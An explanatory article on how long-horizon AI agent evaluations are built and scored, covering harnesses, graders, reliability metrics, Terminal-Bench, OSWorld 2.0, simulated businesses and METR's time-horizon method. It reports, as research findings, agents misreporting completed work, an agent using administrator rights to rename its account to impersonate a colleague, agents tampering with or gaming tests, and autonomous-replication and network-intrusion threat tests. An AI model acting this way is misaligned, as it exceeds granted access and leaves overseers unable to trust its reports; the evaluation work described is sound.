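# Long-horizon agentic evaluations: measuring multi-step AI work on computers and in laboratories

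## What a long-horizon evaluation is and how one is built

A long-horizon agentic evaluation is a test that gives an AI system a goal and a set of tools, lets it take many actions that depend on one another, and grades what it achieved. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with added software that lets it run commands, edit files, click through websites or plan an experiment. Companies run these tests before they sell an agent. Research groups and government institutes run them to estimate what AI systems could do, helpful or harmful, without a person checking each step.

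In older tests of language models, a program or a person compares the model's written answer with an answer key. An agentic evaluation instead grades what the model changed in the world. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, so a test that checked only the message would pass an agent that had booked nothing.

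### From instruction to score

An invented task can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A small company's billing program sometimes charges a customer twice when its connection to the bank times out. The agent's instruction is to repair the fault, refund every customer who paid twice, and leave all other records alone.

The *environment* is where the agent's actions take effect. For this task, the evaluator prepares a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) that holds the billing program's source code and a database of 2,000 payments, 14 of them duplicates.

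The *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It sends the model the instruction and a list of possible actions. The model writes back an action, such as a search of the code for the word "retry". The harness runs the search in the virtual machine, adds the action and its result to the text so far, and sends the longer text back to the model, which writes its next action. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described this loop for GPT-4 and an early Claude. When the text grew longer than the model could read at once, the paper's simplest harness dropped the earliest actions. In the billing task, these might include the search that first located the faulty code.

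An *agent* is the model running in that loop until it stops or its budget ends. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, instead uses "agent" to mean the model and its prompting, and treats the harness separately because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. Under either definition, a score measures the model and harness together.

The *budget* limits the run, here to 300 actions or three hours. The *trajectory* is the full record of every action, result and message in order. Suppose the agent repairs the code, finds 13 of the 14 duplicates, misses one that the bank dated after midnight, and ends with the message "Fault fixed, all refunds issued."

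The *grader*, here a program, then runs hidden tests on the repaired code and compares the payments table with the one a correct solution would leave. It finds one refund missing, so the run fails. Some results can't be checked by a program, such as the tone of an apology to the customers. For these, evaluators use a second language model with a written rubric, or a person. According to Anthropic, programs are fast, cheap and reproducible but may reject valid solutions that take an unexpected form. Model graders handle open-ended work better but need to be calibrated against human judges, who are slow and expensive.

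A grader can check the agent's actions as well as the final state. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, since an agent may reach the right result by an unexpected path. But checking only the final state can miss a forbidden action. If the billing agent had uploaded the customer list to an outside website to sort it, the payments table would look the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a four-part task specification: a condition on the final state, conditions that must hold throughout, a set of authorised actions and a resource budget. Under this specification, a run can complete the task and still break policy. Trajectories can also show that an agent failed a task it could otherwise have solved because the test had a bug, which is partly why the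 UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) analyses them alongside pass rates.

### What "long" can mean

Researchers call a task long because it takes many actions, tokens, hours of elapsed time, or interdependent steps, or because it would take a person many hours. A task can be long by one of these measures and short by another.

A task's length can be measured by counting actions, but the count depends heavily on the harness. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 desktop-computer tasks from XLANG Lab, reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 under two arrangements. With one tool call per step, the model averaged 190.5 steps and 190.5 calls. When the harness accepted several calls per step, the average fell to 103 steps while the number of calls rose to 481.8. The tasks were the same, so these changes don't show that they became shorter or longer.

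Failure also inflates the count. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that an agent that spends 50 actions failing at one simple sub-task has not performed a long task. They define a task's *intrinsic horizon* as the smallest number of effective actions a perfect performer would need to finish it. In their example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has an intrinsic horizon of eight. Applying the definition requires an expert demonstration or a solver that knows the best route, and there may be neither for a day of messy office work.

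Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) measures length by the running total of input and output tokens. It treats this total as a reproducible scale as long as the models and their settings stay fixed. The total also depends on the harness. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends the whole history every time, a 100-step trajectory is 100,000 tokens long, but the model reads about five million tokens.

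Clock time depends on the speed of both the model and everything around it. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), one stage of the analysis took on average 2.8 hours for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.3 hours for one based on GPT-5.4. Part of such a gap may come from the service that runs the model, so *cua-speedrun* (2026) recalculates task times as though every model generated 100 tokens a second. Parallel work also makes clock time harder to interpret, because ten agents can do ten times as much as one in the same hour.

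Dependence between steps is closer to what most researchers mean by a long horizon. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) build workflows in which later activities rely on earlier outputs and on changes to shared records. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, applies the same reasoning on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because anyone could divide the problems among 1,000 people. Debugging a complex system doesn't split up like that, since each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

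Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthen some of their tasks by joining independent ones. They calculate the length of a joined task by adding up the intrinsic horizons of its parts, plus an allowance for switching between goals and checking that work on one has not disturbed another. METR's rule, by contrast, would give little or no credit for that kind of length. Which approach is right depends on the agent's weakness, because joined tasks test whether it can keep track of several goals but show little about whether it can build on its own earlier work.

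*Human task time* is how long a suitably skilled person needs for the task, so it does not depend on the model or harness. It is also the meaning that readers most often misunderstand. A model that can do two-hour tasks has not necessarily worked for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. The *time horizon*, a measure of AI ability built on human task time, therefore describes the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a given success rate, as METR (2026) puts it, and not how long the AI can run unattended.

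One run shows how much the meanings of "long" can differ. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to the wrong person and produced 81 further turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes but changed the outside world only twice, through the renamed account and the message. It was long when measured in actions, but a person who looked Turner up in the staff directory would have needed only a few steps.

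### Scoring repeated attempts and unfinished work

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Evaluators therefore run each task several times. Suppose the billing agent succeeds in 70% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so the chance of at least one success is 97.3%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%.

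Researchers write the single-attempt success rate as pass@1, the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can find a correct solution among several attempts. It suits customer service less well, because an airline passenger who wants to change a ticket can't choose among several attempts.

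Yao and colleagues estimate these chances by running a task n times, counting c successes, and calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With seven successes in ten runs and k = 3, 35 of the 120 possible groups contain only successes, which gives 29.2%. Cubing the observed 70% success rate would give 34.3%. That shortcut overstates reliability on average, because cubing raises the estimate more after a lucky set of runs than it lowers it after an unlucky set. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

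A 70% average can come from an agent that succeeds seven times in ten on every task, or from one that always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three. For the second agent, the average success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time are all 70%. Real agents fall between these two cases. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times per task in simulated versions of consumer and office products. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts, solved 87.6% of tasks at least once and solved 58.8% all three times. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been about 98% and 40%. Many of its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, though on nearly 29% of tasks the result varied from one run to the next.

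All of these measures treat a run as a success or a failure, which loses information when tasks are long. Suppose a *partial-credit* scheme gives the billing agent 40 points for the repair, 40 for the refunds in proportion to how many it made, and 20 for leaving other records alone. The run with 13 refunds, which earned zero under all-or-nothing scoring, would earn 97 points out of 100. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) defends partial credit, arguing that it distinguishes an agent that nearly finishes from one that makes little progress and helps locate where the work went wrong.

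The choice between scoring partial credit and scoring full completion can reverse a ranking. *OSWorld 2.0* checks an average of 27 points per task. With several calls allowed per step, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7, 49.5% against 48.9%, but fully completed fewer tasks, 13.0% against 18.2%. Even the best system, with a partial score of 54.8%, fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. Partial credit is useful for comparing systems that rarely finish, but it is a poor guide to how much usable work they deliver, since nobody is reimbursed for an expense claim that an agent fills in but never submits.

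### Why evaluators moved to such tests

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR, recently renamed from ARC Evals, argued that risk depends on what AI systems do in real environments. Existing benchmarks mostly posed short, self-contained problems such as multiple-choice questions, so they provided little evidence about dangerous abilities. The researchers were worried about "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a system could earn money, acquire computing power, install copies of itself and change strategy when a plan failed.

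They built four agents and twelve tasks that should be easier than replication, from finding a password in a file system to a phishing attack on a student who had consented to take part. The agents managed only the easiest tasks. People watched the runs, intercepted actions that would have affected the outside world, and graded each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. The failures did little to reassure the researchers, since better harnesses or further training could produce a stronger agent from the same model. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2023, described the evaluation of agents as "in its infancy" and cited a success rate of 10.59% for the best GPT-4 agent on a set of realistic web tasks.

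Developers had a more commercial reason. Once they began selling agents that edit code or handle refunds, they could no longer tell from answers to isolated questions whether the product worked. Anthropic describes teams that hear from users that an agent has become worse and can only guess whether it has. If they have a stored set of tasks, they can rerun it after each change and decide in days rather than weeks whether to adopt a new model.

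### Two settings: computers and wet labs

Evaluations on a computer are easy to repeat because the evaluator can save the environment, make a hundred copies and restore the original after every run. Zheng and colleagues give each attempt a fresh copy of the database so that a mistake in one attempt cannot affect the next. Otherwise, the calculations for independent attempts would not apply. A program can also check the final state in moments. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and estimates that these should in theory take about a day. Broken infrastructure, task repairs and checks for cheating extend the process to at least one or two weeks.

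These advantages shrink as the test becomes more realistic. Live websites change their layout, block automated visitors and cannot be reset to an earlier state, so *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own imitations of email, banking and other services. A single pass through its 108 tasks also costs about $7,800, based on the reported cost of about $72 per task for its best system.

Evaluations are harder to run in a *wet lab*, where people or machines physically handle biological or chemical materials, than on a computer. A contaminated cell culture can't be restored to an earlier state, so the experimenter has to thaw new cells and start again. Two dishes from the same batch are similar but not identical, and each attempt uses up reagents. Some instruments return a number that a program can grade, but many results need an assay that takes hours or a trained person at a microscope. Bacteria commonly need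 a night to form visible colonies, however fast the model is. Laboratory evaluators therefore work with far fewer attempts. Because people usually do the physical work, many evaluators measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do with an AI's help than without it.

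## Computer tasks graded by a program

A program can grade a long task only if the task's designer can state in advance what the computer should contain when the task is done. Programmers do this whenever they write automatic tests, so the first large collections of such tasks came from software development. Designers later applied the method to desktops, simulated companies and simulated networks, where the final state is harder to specify.

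### Code and terminal work

SWE-bench, published in 2023, is built from real repairs to open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives an issue, which is a user's report of a fault or missing feature, along with the project's code from before the issue was resolved. The model edits the code, and the grader runs the tests that the human developers added when they closed the issue. Because the issue and tests already exist, a new task takes little work to make. But the developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular repair, and Chen and colleagues cite audits in which a substantial share of apparent solutions passed because the tests were weak or the answer had leaked into the model's training data.

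Terminal-Bench generalises this design. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Terminal Bench*, members of the Laude Institute, one of the project's hosts, had run a competition based on SWE-bench and came to see that benchmark as a special case of a broader design, in which an agent works in some computing environment and tests check the state it leaves that environment in. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works through a terminal, a text window for typing commands and reading the computer's replies. It gets a written instruction and a container, an isolated package of software and files that behaves like a small computer. It can do whatever a person could do by typing commands, until it stops or runs out of time. The first release had 80 tasks, each with its own tests and a verified solution, which shows that the task is possible.

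The suite has needed replacing about as fast as models have improved. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, a set of 89 tasks on which the best agents scored under 65%. Version 2.1 is a repaired edition of those tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.64% on it by 1 October 2026, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks. Vals AI no longer tests new models on version 2.1.

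For version 3.0, the designers wrote harder tasks and changed how they grade them. The agent is told its time limit and may use the internet, but its instructions forbid it to look for solutions to the task. When it finishes, the evaluator's software copies its output files into a second container, where the tests run. The agent never runs in the same container as the tests, which removes many ways of tampering with the result. The output might be a database snapshot, a trained machine-learning model, a formal mathematical proof, the design of a mechanical part or a musical score. Before accepting a task, reviewers try it with a strong agent, the reference solution and an agent that tries to cheat.

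The launch results show that a harder test can separate models more clearly. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.8% and 78.9% on version 2.1, a gap of 4.9 points. On the 74 tasks of version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reported scores of 33.8% and 21.1%, a gap of 12.7 points. The gap was smaller on the older test because both models had solved nearly all the tasks that could have distinguished them.

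Version 4.0 followed with 66 tasks, each with a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. The designers repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Of those eight, two had public solutions, two made models refuse, two had unresolved faults, and two were saturated, which Terminal-Bench defines as solved five times out of five by every model in each of the newest families. This policy keeps the test informative, but scores on 4.0 can't be compared with scores on 3.0. Under the current numbering, a change in the first number means that evaluators must run their agents again, and a change in the second means that they can regrade the stored output. Version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks and updates the graders.

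In late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. These figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, for which the company ran the models itself. The benchmark has 66 tasks, each worth 1.5 points, so about two tasks separate first place from third. A leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points, a margin that would be enough to reorder all four models.

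The choice of harness can change a score by more than such gaps. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a plain harness from the benchmark's team.

### Grading by stages

Terminal-Bench gives no credit for unfinished work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps its terminals and containers but divides each task into stages. The 46 tasks include reproducing published experiments, playing long games and repairing scientific software, such as a program that counts cells in microscope images. For the repair tasks, the agent receives a complete project that the designers deliberately broke. It can run a few simple public tests, but these count for little of the score. Most of the credit depends on hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values, added noise or rotated images, so an agent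 that merely writes the expected answers into its program gains little.

The grader gives each stage *k* a result *r* between 0 and 1. Some stages are all-or-nothing, such as whether a service responds. Others are continuous: a reproduced measurement might earn 1 if it falls within tolerance of the original and progressively less as the error grows. Each stage also has a weight *w*, and the task's reward *R* is the weighted average:

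*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Suppose ten tasks have five equal stages each, and an agent finishes four stages on eight tasks and all five on the other two. All-or-nothing scoring gives it 2 out of 10, or 20%. Partial credit gives it 8 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 42 stages out of 50, or 84%. A reader who sees only the 84% might expect the agent to finish most tasks, while one who sees only the 20% might think it barely gets started.

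A partial score also depends on how much the designer thinks each stage is worth. Li and colleagues weight stages equally by default but give the final goal more weight when they judge it necessary. If the last stage in the example counted four times as much as each of the others, a task with four finished stages would earn 4 out of 8, and the agent's total would fall from 84% to 60%. "Partial credit" may therefore mean different things in different suites.

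Li and colleagues scored 782 runs across 17 models and 46 tasks. Only 50 runs reached a reward of 0.95, their usual threshold for success, and 241 earned less than 0.05. The remaining 491 made partial progress, which a pass-or-fail grader would have recorded as zero. Grok 4.5 did best, passing 28.3% of tasks at the 0.95 threshold and 19.6% when every check had to succeed. Ten of the 17 models passed no tasks under the stricter rule, so it could not distinguish between them. One of the ten, Kimi K2.6, also passed no tasks at 0.95, but it came close five times and had an average reward of 0.25.

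*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026) fixes faults in the original tasks, adds 31 more and raises the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours. Thirty of the new tasks are reconstruction tasks. The designers run a working scientific or engineering program with different settings and show the agent the inputs and outputs of six runs. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way, and the grader compares the two programs on three runs that the agent has not seen. The original program produces the answer key, so no one has to write one by hand. On these tasks the average score across all models was 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with a six-stage scale.

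The paper concludes from this gap that pass-or-fail grading counts hours of useful progress as total failure. But a program that matches the original on only some inputs can't safely replace it.

GPT-6 Astra leads on version 2.0. It reached a reward of 0.95 on 37 of the 77 tasks (48.1%) and a perfect reward on 42.9%, and its average reward was 0.69. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.95 on 32 tasks. Astra's lead comes from the reconstruction tasks, where it reached 0.95 on 24 and Sol did on 18. On the other 47 tasks, nearly all from the original suite, Sol reached 0.95 on 14 and Astra on 13.

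Sol had solved seven of the original 46 tasks, so its count doubled on almost the same set. The longer time limit and the repairs to the tasks are both plausible reasons, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

Another feature of the design probably helps the agents. When an agent in version 2.0 says it has finished, the harness checks the claim and, if it is wrong, sends the agent back to work. This makes premature claims easy to count, but the agent also learns that its work is unfinished, which a worker without access to the hidden tests would have to discover alone.

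When the stages of a task form a chain, the number completed shows how far an agent got. AISI runs a simulated company network, with no active defenders, on which an agent must complete 32 steps from first entry to full control. The average number of steps completed within a budget of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An all-or-nothing score would have missed this progress because no run had finished the chain. AISI reported the first complete runs in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. That average is 69% of the steps, but later steps take longer. AISI estimated that an earlier model, which reached step 22 in its best run, had covered about six of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole chain, or 43% of the work.

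### Web and desktop work

WebArena (2023) tests agents on working copies of websites and checks the result. The best GPT-4 agent initially completed 10.59% of the tasks. OSWorld extended this approach to the whole desktop, which agents operate with a mouse and keyboard. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes OSWorld as a set of 369 tasks on Ubuntu, Windows and macOS, many of which involve more than one application. After the agent stops, a program inspects the files and settings and returns a pass or a fail.

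OSWorld's tasks are short. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and agents average about 30 steps. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected edition, and the top system had scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim in an old-fashioned company portal. It must read the reimbursement rules in a PDF, collect receipts from an email inbox, match them to bank charges and recover an employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, an email arrives that changes what should be claimed. If two documents conflict, the agent can ask a simulated user, a language model that has only the facts the designers gave it.

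In the designers' own runs, the agent received a screenshot after every step and could take up to 500 steps. It could click, type and drag, or open a terminal inside the simulated computer. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort working through code, files and direct connections to the software instead of the graphical interface, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. This is allowed because the grader checks only the final state, using an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that the agent can get desktop work done than that it can use a graphical interface as a person does.

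For checkpoints that need judgement, such as whether an edited image meets a visual requirement, a language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions. These answers make up 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for one task. The designers also looked for checkers that would accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. For a task that required the shortest walking route, a checker that tested only the waypoints would have accepted a driving route. A rigid checker for another task might have rejected a correct answer over harmless differences in format. Two people completed each task from start to finish before the designers accepted it.

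The strongest system in June, Claude Opus 4.8, passed every checkpoint on 20.6% of tasks and averaged 54.8% in partial credit. In September, OpenAI published an average partial credit of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is comparable to Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not its 20.6%.

Even the 54.8% and 72.6% scores aren't directly comparable. According to Steel.dev's leaderboard, the Astra score comes from a revised release of the tasks dated 8 August, covers only the subset that can run offline, and simulates delays at roughly 40 minutes per task. It is also the best result across the effort settings OpenAI tried. The June score comes from the original release at one effort setting.

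It isn't possible to work out a completion rate from the partial score either, as other entries show:

| System | Every checkpoint passed | Partial credit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Designers' own run, June release |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Reported by its maker, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 44.33% | 77.67% | Benchmark leaderboard, October |
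| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Reported by its maker, August release with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Reported by its maker, August release, offline subset |

Simular Sai has almost the same partial credit as Astra and completes 28.25% of tasks. Muse Spark 1.3 has slightly less partial credit (69.56%) but completes 39.25%. An agent with 72.6% partial credit could therefore plausibly complete between a quarter and two-fifths of its tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem by charting only the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint.

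Combining the two measures gives each model's average credit on the tasks it did not finish. If a completed task earns full credit, that average was about 43% for Opus 4.8 and about 60% for Opus 5. Opus 5 finished more tasks and also got further into the others. Its failed checkpoints must also be concentrated in particular tasks, because if it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 77.67%, it would have completed about one task in a thousand.

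The Opus 5 figures warrant caution because the October leaderboard of *OSWorld 2.0* has a second row for the same model, effort setting and way of batching actions, with a completion rate of 31.43% rather than 44.33%. The page has no explanation for the difference. A revised set of tasks could explain it. Missing tasks could too, since 44.33% isn't a whole number of tasks out of 108 but would match 43 out of 97.

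Researchers who test new harnesses also change other conditions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a tool for running commands in addition to the mouse and keyboard. In the official runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the judgement calls and plays the user. *LongHorizon-Harness* uses Qwen3.7-Plus for both roles, and this is also the model being tested, so it grades its own work on everything except the programmatic checks.

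### Simulated workplaces and businesses

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the role of an employee at a simulated software firm, where it has to deal with colleagues as well as files. Its scoring rule is a compromise between the two methods. An agent gets full marks for a completed task and, for an unfinished one, half the credit for the checkpoints it has passed. In the example of ten tasks with five stages each, the eight unfinished tasks would earn 40% each, for a total score of 52%.

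In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, an agent runs one simulated vending machine over roughly 2,000 messages. It finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and tries to stay solvent. Its score is the money it has accumulated, because an ongoing business has no finished state to compare with an answer key. A sequel extends the simulation to a full year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Language models write the suppliers' replies, so a high score may partly reflect a lucky conversation, and an agent may persuade a supplier to accept terms that no real firm would.

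Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that luck in *E-Commerce Bench*. The agent starts the year with ¥100,000 on a simulated Chinese marketplace and may run up to four online shops. It has 18 tools for tasks such as searching for products, messaging suppliers, changing prices and shipping orders, and nearly every use takes time from a 600-minute working day. Checking a bank balance takes ten minutes and opening a shop takes an hour. The 6,886 products and 576 suppliers come from data on Taobao and Tmall, two large Chinese shopping platforms. About a quarter of the suppliers are dishonest.

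Fixed formulas determine how many customers buy at a given price and whether a supplier accepts an offer. A language model puts the supplier's decision into words but cannot change it. The same actions in the same simulated year therefore lead to the same sales. The agents' actions still vary between runs, so the researchers ran each of the 18 models through five separate simulated years.

A year of activity exceeds the 128,000 tokens that each model could read at once. When the running text reaches 120,000 tokens, the harness deletes the oldest actions and results. The agent knows this will happen and may keep up to 20 notes that survive the deletion. Some agents need the notes much more than others because they lose more text. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns and lost about four times the 128,000-token limit, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628 turns and lost nearly nineteen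 times the limit.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most by a wide margin, ending the year with an average of ¥1,431,425. It ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but finished in the middle of the field on profit. Four models went bankrupt in at least one of their five years. Fan and colleagues also examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item by an agent from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the models, they found no clear sign that the agent got better prices as the year went on. One exception was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which the researchers' own company makes.

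A model's final cash total is an odd measure of its ability because profits from one month pay for stock in the next, so a small early advantage can multiply. A model that ends with three times the cash of another has not necessarily managed three times as well. For this reason, Fan and colleagues report six further measures. The total also depends on how the designers set demand, fees and fraud. If they had made dishonest suppliers more common, GPT-5.6 Sol might have lost some of its lead.

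### What a program can and cannot check

Program-graded suites are best suited to comparing two systems under the same conditions. Evaluators can restore the environment, repeat each task, and change either the model or the harness while keeping the other fixed. If they find a fault in a grader, they can fix it and regrade the stored output without paying for new runs. No other kind of long-horizon evaluation allows this much repetition for the price, but comparisons are valid only when the conditions match, as the OSWorld 2.0 figures show.

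Developers can use the same graders for training, which affects what the scores mean. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 15,000 terminal tasks using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model never improved on its starting point when they rewarded only complete success, but its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0% when they rewarded each check that passed. None of the training tasks came from the benchmark, so memorisation doesn't explain the gain. But the model practised only work that a program can check, and its progress may not carry over to other kinds of work.

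Chen and colleagues raise a related concern that, with partial credit, an agent can score higher in both training and evaluation without becoming more useful if its trainers and evaluators share a mistaken idea of what counts as progress.

The tasks are also less typical of office work than they appear from their settings. Companies seldom publish their internal workflows. For OSWorld 2.0, a small team of trained annotators devised about 90% of the tasks after watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software. The team found interviews with practitioners productive but expensive, and questionnaires yielded few usable tasks.

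Most of all, designers need a solution that their grader can recognise. Every task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has a reference solution that earns full marks, which rules out problems that nobody has solved. When an OSWorld 2.0 task had a limited range of acceptable results, the team adjusted its checkers. When the range was too wide, the team narrowed the instruction or removed the task. An instruction to write a convincing grant proposal, or to advise a manager on which of two projects to cancel, would have to be made more specific before it could enter such a suite, although interpreting a vague request is often a large part of the job.

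## Timing people: how human hours become a measure of AI ability

As the successive versions of Terminal-Bench show, a percentage score applies only to the suite that produced it. In March 2025, METR proposed measuring tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, a scale meant to outlast any one set of tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on 170 tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and calculated each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

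In 2023 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested describing an AI system by how much working time experts would need to match it. A "one-month" system would outperform most experts given a month for the job. Kwa and colleagues later made this idea measurable.

### Three sources of tasks

Most of the tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The full collection has 189 tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026), and Kwa and colleagues used 97 of them. The shortest, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, take a person about a minute. In a nine-minute task, the agent finds and fixes a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it writes a program that converts data from one format to another and has to infer the conversion rules from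 examples. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours. A program scores every result, and an agent can do all the work by typing commands.

RE-Bench adds seven machine learning research problems, such as making a training script run faster without changing its behaviour. METR assigns each a fixed length of eight hours.

The third source, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), consists of 66 questions that take a person between one and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files, including "credentials.txt", is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote these questions because they wanted a trend that began with GPT-2 in 2019, and models of that period couldn't complete longer tasks. GPT-3 scored zero on both HCAST and RE-Bench. The question writers did not look at any model's answers, so they couldn't pick questions that fit the trend more neatly.

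### From people's attempts to a task length

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to catch cheating. METR's own staff answered the SWAA questions in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, too much for a task that takes two seconds. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

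Each HCAST task has a target score. If a person reaches it, their time counts towards the task's length, and if several people reach it, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours. The product of these times is eight, and its cube root gives a task length of two hours. The ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes. METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times differ by multiples more than by fixed amounts, and because it better predicts the success of AI models. Kwa says ordinary averages would make the task lengths about 25% longer.

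Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and METR ignored the times of the others. For 21 HCAST tasks it had no usable attempt, so researchers estimated their lengths from informal test runs and from similar tasks.

RE-Bench instead gives people eight hours to score as high as they can. The average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours becomes the pass mark, and an agent that reaches it counts as having done an eight-hour task, however quickly it worked.

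### From an agent's runs to a curve

Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded every run as a pass or a fail. METR gave agents the same tools as the people and ran them in general-purpose harnesses, with no prompts written for particular HCAST or RE-Bench tasks.

Agents pass fewer tasks as the tasks get longer. To find the length at which an agent's success rate crosses 50%, Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, to its results:

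*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human task time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, whatever the value of *β*. A program searches for the *h* and *β* that make the agent's actual passes and fails most probable. Some tasks are closely related, such as making a 3-by-3 crossword and a 5-by-5 one, so each task from a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*. Four related tasks then count as much as two unrelated ones.

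Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

On the original suite, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. At 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25, so 27 = 289 × 0.25^(1/*β*). Dividing by 289 leaves 0.093 = 0.25^(1/*β*). Taking logarithms of both sides gives 1/*β* = 1.71, so *β* is about 0.58. With both values known, the curve predicts a success rate for a task of any length:

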